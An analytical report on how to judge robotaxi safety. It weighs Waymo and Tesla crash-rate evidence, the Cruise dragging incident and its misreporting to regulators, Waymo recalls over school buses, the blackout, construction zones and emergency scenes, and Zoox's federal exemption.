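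Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, analyzed the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Their paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over nearly 50 million miles, from July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes, and the injury figure almost exactly matches Waymo's own.

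Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so drivers who hit a Waymo from behind probably cause most of Waymo's remaining rear-end injuries.

The question is settled for injury crashes on these streets, because the reduction is several times larger than any plausible error in the benchmark and people outside Waymo have found similar reductions.

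### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and says this is because it hasn't driven enough miles. Its total was 127 million miles in September 2025. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have had a 20% chance of driving that far without a death.

At that rate, Waymo would need 238 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. It has now driven further than that, but two people had already died by 2025 in crashes involving its cars. In one, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider. Neither death seems to have been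 the Waymo's fault, but the benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault, so the comparison has to include them.

The claim that Waymo's cars kill fewer people therefore depends on data about serious injuries. The inference is reasonable, because deaths and serious injuries both usually come from hard impacts, and a car that avoids most hard impacts ought to avoid most deaths. But it assumes that deaths fall roughly in proportion to serious injuries. By Waymo's definition, its three crashes with a serious injury or death should include both fatal crashes, whereas fewer than one in ten such crashes is fatal for human drivers. Other drivers seem to have caused both fatal crashes, and three crashes are far too few to establish a ratio, so nobody can yet check the assumption against Waymo's own record.

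Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the initiating driver and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the software handles the situations in which people die, although a reconstruction can't include a fault that only the automated system would introduce.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On Tesla's earnings call in July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". According to Smart Cities Dive, he said the only reports were of other vehicles hitting a stationary Tesla. A column quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that Tesla decides what "notable" means.

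Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes in 0.38 million miles, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be about 7.9 per million miles (three divided by the mileage). Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 across its cities and 3.25 in Austin, where Tesla's service began. Tesla's record would therefore be compatible with injury crashes at twice the human rate. At the Austin rate, human drivers would average only about 1.2 injury crashes over 0.38 million miles and would have a 29% chance of none.

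The comparison may even make Tesla look safer than it is. The Standard reports that Tesla's service often covers only outlying areas, where the human crash rate is probably lower than on Waymo's busier streets.

Tesla could fairly soon show that its injury-crash rate is no worse than the Austin benchmark, which would take about 920,000 miles without an injury crash. For deaths, 380,000 miles is about 0.14% of the distance in RAND's simplest case.

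Tesla has more miles if it counts those with a safety monitor in the car. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July, so about 2.1 million were supervised. If the monitor prevents a share p of the crashes that the software would otherwise have, then

observed crash rate = (1 − p) × the software's own rate

A monitor who prevents nine crashes in ten makes the software look ten times safer than it is. At that rate, a supervised fleet that crashed half as often as human drivers would, without its monitors, crash five times as often as human drivers. Without Tesla's records of interventions, nobody outside the company can work out what share of crashes its monitors prevent.

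*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found in early San Francisco data that automated vehicles with a safety driver crashed about as often as human-driven ones. The crash rate alone doesn't show whether the software drove well or the safety drivers often corrected its mistakes.

Tesla's reported crashes are also weak evidence, though they look bad. Fortune (2026) counted 14 in Austin between June 2025 and mid-January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It calculated that this was four times the human rate by Tesla's own benchmark and worse still by NHTSA's. But companies must report very minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police, and any allowance made for this in Waymo's record has to be made in Tesla's too. At Waymo, 41% of reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed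 by less than 1 mile an hour.

AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, by a self-described Tesla sceptic, goes through the raw reports and concludes that they prove only that Waymo does very well.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

IIHS estimates that human drivers don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo's results for airbags and serious injuries don't depend on any such correction. However, its serious-injury count could be too low, because Waymo classes an injury as serious only after obtaining the police report and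 marks the case "unknown" until then.

Local police practice may also explain why IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Yet Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes is in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may be responsible for the mismatch. The safest choice for a licensing rule is an outcome that both police and companies would record, such as an airbag deployment.

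One objection is that Waymo's cars are newer and have more modern equipment than the average human-driven car. Swiss Re therefore also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) reports 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for this group. The newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than human-driven cars overall, so the objection is sound in principle, but vehicle age explains very little of the gap.

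In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineering professor Henry Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, while people also drive on highways. Waymo's benchmark uses the same kinds of street in the same counties, which avoids the serious flaw that a comparison with the national average would have. However, the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage is reported as an annual average. People crash more per mile late at night, so the lack of adjustment could favour either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars are busiest.

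The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says, correctly, that this is the right comparison for measuring the effect on a city's roads as they are. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver might want a different comparison, but Waymo says that no public data give crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

A report in New York tried to compare Waymo with the city's professional ride-hail drivers anyway and found Waymo more dangerous. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replies that the San Francisco crash at the red light makes up a third of the report's statistical case.

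**Company authorship.** Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies, and Waymo supplies the mileage used to calculate every crash rate. The IIHS study was written outside Waymo but still relies on the company's mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes, whatever the mileage. Its results point the same way as Waymo's, but this method can't measure how often the cars crash.

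### Updates and new places

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because nobody can be sure the next version won't be dangerous. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent. It did drive about 79% of the 271 million miles after January 2025, but that doesn't address Koopman's concern about the next version.

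Restarting the mile count with each new software version would be less of a burden than it sounds. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. Over 2 million miles, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes and Waymo, at its present rate, about 1.3. Two or fewer would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the new version has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, and Waymo would have about an 85% chance of getting that result in half a week. For serious injuries, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, which takes under four weeks. For deaths, it would need more than a year without one, and the software would have changed again by then.

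A small company would take far longer at every step. Even Waymo gets this evidence only after the new version is on the road, so a regulator could use it to withdraw an approval quickly but not to decide whether to grant one.

A safety record from one place also may not hold in another. Waymo's injury rates in five cities range only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, which is some reason to expect about the same in a sixth city with similar streets and weather. But none of these cities gets much snow. Waymo also leaves freeways out of its results because it has driven too little on them, so the rates don't cover collisions at 65 miles an hour, which tend to be more severe than those at 30.

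Waymo's record in Austin shows how uncertain early results can be. IIHS found that Waymo had 4% more crashes there than human drivers, on a small sample (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's later and much larger sample shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different things, but a licensing authority that relied on the first months in Austin could easily have reached the wrong answer.

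Insurers face the same question when they price a fleet in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies an actuarial method to it. Actuaries give a short record partial weight, which grows as local miles accumulate, and base the rest of the estimate on broader experience. A regulator could do the same, but it would have to decide how much weight to give Phoenix miles when estimating risk in Boston, and it can't determine that from Phoenix crash data.

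### Zipper against Piper

Zipper's January 2026 article makes several of these objections, and Kelsey Piper's reply in The Argument addresses most of them. Zipper begins with mistakes that people wouldn't make, such as driving into floodwater or through a police standoff. Piper asks how often such mistakes happen compared with the human mistakes the cars avoid. If the question is how many people get hurt, Piper is right, because the injury count already reflects both kinds of mistake.

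They also disagree about whether outsiders have the data they need. Zipper quotes Liu, who said "we don't have the raw data" and wanted controlled experiments. Piper points out that anyone can download Waymo's crash reports. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and whose team checks those reports, told Piper that nothing obvious was missing from the crash statistics. But he agreed that outside researchers should do some of the work that only Waymo had done, such as classifying human crashes in San Francisco. IIHS published its study six months later.

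Zipper makes a stronger point about the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but it doesn't publish how often the staff step in. The missing figure doesn't undermine the existing record, which covers the cars and their helpers together, but that record might not hold if Waymo gave each helper many more cars to look after.

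Koopman noted that about half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger and that there is never a driver to injure, so he would expect a third as much harm to occupants as in ordinary taxis. Piper answers that airbags also go off in empty Waymos, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injuries. Both reductions are now 82%, so empty seats can't account for much of the result.

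The sharpest disagreement is over the two deaths. Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, who divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two and got one death per 64 million miles. That is worse than the human rate of about one death per 80 million miles.

Piper objects that this comparison mixes two kinds of rate. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, together they have driven 200,000 miles per death, but each has driven only 100,000 miles per fatal crash. The human figure of 80 million is miles per death, while Waymo's 64 million is miles per fatal crash, counted car by car. Piper calculates that human drivers, counted the same way as Waymo, are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, which is slightly worse than Waymo's rate.

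Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. This gives Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of the other, or 0.47 deaths in total, compared with the 1.6 that human drivers would have had.

Piper is right about the arithmetic, but all these calculations use the same two crashes, and none can show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. More miles reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Even if Waymo had no further fatal crash by June 2026, ordinary drivers covering the same miles would be expected to have 4.8 at the car-by-car human rate, and would still have about a 14% chance of having two or fewer. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need around 2 billion miles.

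Both writers accept that there have been too few deaths to draw conclusions from. Zipper then concludes that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. That doesn't follow, because there were already plenty of Waymo crashes on city streets to count. Piper never answers the objection about software updates, Zipper's best argument against treating a good record as permanent.

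Zipper's last safety argument is that extra travel could cancel the gain from safer cars. Piper treats this as a question about traffic, separate from Waymo's safety record. Waymo says on its site that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, which understates its results. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo cars could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased.

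## Cruise and Waymo: failures that crash rates did not show

Regulators acted against both Cruise and Waymo while the companies were publishing crash rates well below those of human drivers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its California permits in October 2023, and GM gave up on robotaxis 14 months later. Waymo recalled its software several times in 2025 and 2026 but kept its cars on the road.

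### Cruise's record before the crash

After its first million driverless miles, Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, published on September 27, 2023, revised these figures to 65%, 94% and 74% because it used a new benchmark, based on 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in the city.

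Cruise put the ride-hail drivers' rate at 11.76 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, so a 74% reduction means its own cars had about three per million miles. A fleet no safer than the ride-hail drivers would have had only about a 0.3% chance of so few crashes. Cruise therefore passed the easiest version of the data-only test, in which an ADS must crash less often than people do. It had not yet proved that it met Musk's threshold of half the human rate, because a fleet at exactly half the rate would have had three crashes or fewer about 16% of the time.

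### What the Cruise car did on October 2, 2023

Five days after Cruise published the new figures, a pedestrian crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal and stopped in the road, blocked by oncoming traffic. A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody aboard.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timings into a single sequence:

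| Seconds before or after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian cross, but the software doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
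| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car starts moving again, with the pedestrian underneath |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The software's response to a crash depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. It required an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but allowed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. The software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The pedestrian was too low and too close for the car's laser sensors to detect, except for one raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed the pedestrian beside the car.

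Two further errors kept the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time, but the software never recognised them. The car could have gone on for 100 feet but stopped after 20, because a wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's body and the software treated the uneven wheel speeds as a mechanical problem. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

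Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. Engineers call this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that every part works as designed but the design doesn't handle the situation. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. Koopman is more critical of the car's driving before the impact. The car sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, and he cites Exponent's calculation that braking as soon as the pedestrian re-entered the lane would have avoided contact.

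A crash-rate threshold would not have caught this failure. The event counts as one injury crash whether or not the car drags anyone, and it might not count at all in Cruise's figure for crashes its cars mainly caused. Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles by then. At the benchmark rate Waymo now uses, human drivers would average about one crash causing serious injury or death over that distance, so even a count of severe crashes would have looked normal.

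The software that controls a car's behaviour after a crash gets a real trial only when the car hits something, so a fleet that rarely crashes produces very little evidence about it. Cruise had only three crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, which was a good sign about its driving, but they gave hardly any information about what its cars would do with a person underneath.

### What Cruise told regulators

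By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, and it appeared as "the biggest issue" in notes for a meeting with NHTSA. Staff planned to disclose it by playing a 45-second video and answering questions. According to Quinn Emanuel, a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video properly that afternoon and asked about it. Journalists got a version that ended before the dragging.

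California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives an account that is worse for Cruise. It states that the footage Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned what happened next from another agency. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. The written record is clearer, because Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. Outsiders use these reports to study how ADS vehicles crash.

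The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff also asked whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation. Koopman reports that Vogt called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. Cruise was thus using its good average as a reason not to stop for a fault it had just discovered, one that every car with the same software could have repeated.

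The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24 on two separate grounds: that the cars were unsafe, given how this one had behaved after the crash, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Neither ground depended on a crash rate. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that the order covered both commercial service and driverless testing, though Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

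Cruise fixed the software fairly quickly. In November it recalled 950 vehicles, and according to NHTSA records, the company said an updated car would have stayed still on October 2. Restoring trust was harder. Eleven employees connected with the briefings left, and Vogt resigned.

The penalties all concerned reporting. Fortune (2024) reported that the allegations of a cover-up could bring a fine of $1.5 million, and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Although the crash clearly damaged Cruise, GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the robotaxi business when it stopped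 funding it on December 10, 2024.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. The later admission is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) had already pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Luu argues that conduct condemned in the report is normal in technology companies and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, regulators should expect other developers to behave similarly unless someone makes them act differently.

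Data-only licensing depends on honest data even more than other systems do, because the regulator has no test or design review to fall back on. An advocate could add a rule that a company loses its licence if it hides anything, but the regulator would still need a way to find out. In the Cruise case, the DMV found out from another agency.

### School buses

Waymo's problems were mostly failures to follow rules or get out of the way. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because the children may cross the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stop properly for one. In Austin, cameras on the buses had recorded many more cases, and they went on recording them as Waymo issued fixes:

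| Waymo's action | What the Austin school district reported afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Letter of November 5, 2025, stating that software updates were in place | Five more illegal passes by the time the total reached 19 |
| Further updates in place by November 17 | A 20th citation by December 1 |
| Recall of 3,067 vehicles in December | 23 passes by late January 2026 |

The first row comes from Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the second from The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* and the third from Education Week (2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry in January, covering incidents on January 12 and 14, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

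The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo refused the district's request because it believed the latest updates were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

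Waymo said that nobody had been hurt. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, it also said that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. That may be true, since human drivers in Austin illegally pass a little over 7,000 school buses a year. But a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group encountered, and Waymo's statement didn't include it.

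A crash-rate threshold would have missed the problem. Waymo even cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries when it announced the recall, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, there would be a 99.8% chance that 23 passes hurt nobody, and the danger would probably not show up in crash data until the fleet had made thousands more.

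### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and Waymo eventually suspended service. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

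Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the San Francisco blackout (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). It also said the scale of the outage had overwhelmed parts of its system (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025).

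Asking for help works well when few cars need it at once. If 1,500 cars ask at the same time and each answer takes 30 seconds, 50 helpers need 15 minutes to answer them all. The waiting cars block the road and slow everyone else. Millions of ordinary miles provide no evidence about this problem, because so many cars never needed help at once during those miles.

Stationary cars seldom injure anyone, so the blackout would have counted as a safe day under a threshold based on crashes. Crash statistics also leave out patients whose ambulances are delayed.

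Cruise's cars had also stalled in traffic before 2023, which drew heavy criticism. Koopman suggests that this criticism may help explain why Cruise designed its cars to pull over so quickly after a collision. The car on 5th Street should have stayed put, while the cars in the blackout should have kept moving. A regulator who measures only one of these errors, moving or stopping at the wrong time, encourages developers to commit the other.

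### Freeway construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes one case in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

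The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 its safety board decided on a recall. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that there had been more than a dozen incidents since early April and that this was Waymo's second recall in just over a month. Waymo began updating the cars on June 16, started to resume freeway service on June 25, and had the new software on every affected car by June 29.

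Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so even a very strict threshold would not have revealed this fault. Road workers, who are on only a small part of the road network but stand close to fast traffic, were most at risk.

### Emergency crews

On June 24, 2026, Waymo (2026) published another crash comparison that strongly favoured its cars. Two weeks later, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "disturbing trend". In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

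Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concludes that the letter was aimed at Waymo, which then ran driverless cars in 11 American cities. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo. In one, a police officer was responding to a mass shooting. In June, another officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

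Morrison called the problem a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", a phrase Vogt had used about the dragging. Morrison asked developers to fix the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear how they would do it. His letter set no penalty. The agency was calling such vehicles a public danger just after Waymo had published some of its best results, so the complaint had little to do with the crash record. A crash-rate threshold would have covered only the cases that ended in a collision.

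### One fault in every car

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. If 1,000 of them meet the same unusual situation and each has a 1% chance of handling it badly, about ten will do so, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 17. If 1,000 vehicles run the same software and there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that makes them all fail, the average is still ten failures, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

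In general, for N vehicles that each have a chance p of failing, the variance (a measure of how far the result tends to fall from the average) is

Np(1 − p) if they fail independently

N²p(1 − p) if they all fail together

With 1,000 vehicles, the second is 1,000 times larger. A crash rate is an average, so it can't distinguish between the two cases. A fleet with the shared fault has a perfect record until the unusual situation arises.

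Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in its construction-zone recall had the defect, though only a few entered a closed lane. Human drivers share some risks too, such as black ice and New Year's Eve. But seven cars making the same mistake on one day are not seven independent pieces of evidence. The margins of error usually given for crash rates are calculated as if crashes were independent, so they are too narrow if crashes come in clusters.

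A shared fault also makes punishment awkward. If one person kept illegally passing school buses, a court could take away that person's licence without affecting other drivers. Counted as a single driver, Waymo's software received 20 citations in about four months and would have lost its licence well before the last one. But Waymo equates its first 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. At that rate, the 21.1 million miles it had driven in Austin by June 2026 equal about 24 lifetimes, or roughly one recorded pass per lifetime. The true rate during the school year was higher, because many of those miles came later. Still, the software may not have been much worse than an ordinary driver, even though the citation count alone makes it look that way.

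Shared software lets one correction reach every car. Waymo updated its whole driverless freeway fleet in two weeks, and nobody can retrain 3,871 human drivers that fast. But if a correction doesn't work, it fails in every car, as happened with the school buses.

### More kinds of data, and recalls instead of bans

Supporters of data-only licensing can reply that all these failures are measurable, so the regulator simply needs more kinds of data. For most of them, it is easy to think of a suitable measure:

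| Failure | What to count | Out of how many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dragging | Cars that move before anyone has located the injured person | Collisions with people |
| School buses | Illegal passes | Stopped buses met |
| Blackout | Cars that block traffic | Dark signals reached |
| Construction zones | Entries into closed lanes | Closures met |
| Emergency scenes | Times crews have to wait for a car or move it | Emergency scenes met |

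This is a good reply, and such measures would be considerably better than a crash rate. A school-bus measure could work within weeks because a large fleet meets many buses, but collisions with people are so rare that the regulator would have to measure dragging in simulation or on a test track. Someone must also think of each measure beforehand. A regulator can count crashes without predicting how they will happen, but one who had never imagined 1,500 robotaxis stuck in a blackout wouldn't have asked for a count of stalls.

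Adding these measures also changes the proposal, whose original claim was that a good enough safety record would make performance standards unnecessary. A requirement to stop for 99.9% of school buses is such a standard for one driving skill, much like the driving-competence tests that NHTSA has begun to develop, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Much of the evidence also came from outside the companies. The Austin district had cameras on its buses, and emergency crews reported the cars that got in their way. A city without bus cameras might never have learned about the illegal passes.

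The other reply is that recalls corrected Waymo's faults without a ban. The construction-zone recall is the best example, because Waymo found the problem, took its cars off the freeways and sent out new software before anyone was reported hurt. The school-bus recall is weaker support, since the violations continued afterwards.

Waymo's safety record is a strong argument against grounding its whole fleet over a fault that has hurt nobody. At the pace Waymo was driving in spring 2026, each week of suspension would have meant roughly 12 more injury crashes if human drivers had taken over all its miles, so a complete ban would probably have done more harm than good.

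This argument is much weaker against a narrow restriction. Austin's schools wanted Waymo's cars off the road for a few hours on school days while engineers worked on the problem, which would have sacrificed little of the safety benefit. Waymo refused, but five months later it voluntarily adopted a similar limit, keeping its cars off freeways until the software was ready.

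## Zoox, the Cybercab and the planned US driving-competence tests

Unlike Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have built robotaxis without steering wheels, pedals or mirrors, although several federal vehicle standards assume a human driver. In July 2026, Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, got permission to charge for rides, four years after it first declared that its vehicle met the rules. Tesla decided it needed no permission and put its Cybercab into service in Austin on September 3, 2026.

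### What an exemption requires

A manufacturer that wants to sell non-complying vehicles, or run them commercially, can ask NHTSA for a general exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four legal grounds, of which the manufacturer needs only one:

1. Complying would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
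2. The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without lowering safety unreasonably.
4. The standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles that comply.

NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

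Zoox relied on the fourth ground, which slightly resembles data-only licensing in that it sets a level of safety and leaves the design open. However, NHTSA compares the vehicle with other vehicles that meet the standards, not with human drivers, and doesn't require a record on the road. It can use the standards to compare a Zoox's brakes with an ordinary car's, but not to assess the vehicle's decisions about when to brake.

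NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, made much the same distinction when he announced the result. According to Carrier Management (2026), he said Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately.

The agency handles that second question through conditions. It used to attach conditions to general exemptions only occasionally, and those conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. Under a change announced in June 2025, it can issue "operational authorizations", which set out what the vehicles may do for now and can be revised without a new exemption. NHTSA argues that fixed conditions suit an ADS poorly, because a small, slow local service can grow into something with entirely different capabilities. But new authorisations seem to follow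 changes in the service, so an ordinary software update might not trigger one.

### How Zoox got its exemption

Zoox first took the ordinary route of certifying for itself that its vehicles met the standards. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating whether they did. Zoox said in a letter to the agency that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the rules, but recognised that NHTSA read the rules differently. In NHTSA's view, even a vehicle driven only by an automated driving system must have certain hand and foot controls, and aids to human vision such as wipers and mirrors.

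The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation without ruling that Zoox had been right. The agency granted Zoox a demonstration exemption, a separate kind for research and display. According to Just Auto, Zoox had to remove or conceal any claim that its vehicles met all the federal standards. It could then give rides but not charge for them.

Zoox needed the general exemption to offer paid rides. It answered questions from NHTSA in January 2026, and in March the agency opened the application to public comment for 30 days. The public file includes an owner's manual, an airbag label, a rescue sheet, and a guide and training material for emergency crews. Zoox also filed confidential appendices, so outsiders can't judge all the evidence that the vehicle is safe.

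NHTSA announced its approval on July 30. The grant runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. It waives parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and occupant crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). The waived part of the crash protection standard concerns where the airbag warning labels go, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

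The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so 5,000 in all. Carrier Management gives the main conditions:

- Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, beyond what the agency asks of other companies.
- Its remote operators must all be in the United States.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.
- It may not sell any of them to the public.

Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety issues. One condition of the exemption, the report on stops, lets NHTSA learn about a failure like Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout without waiting for a collision.

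The cap is also large enough to produce useful evidence. In spring 2026 Waymo's cars each covered roughly 1,000 miles a week. At that pace 2,500 vehicles would cover 2.5 million miles a week. If they had no injury crashes, they could show in under three days, by Waymo's benchmark, that they cause no more such crashes than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take 238 million miles without one, or about 95 weeks of the two-year exemption. Zoox would need longer because it won't start with 2,500 vehicles. The exemption could therefore expire before anyone knows the fleet's death rate, and NHTSA would have to rely on injuries and the stops in deciding what to do next.

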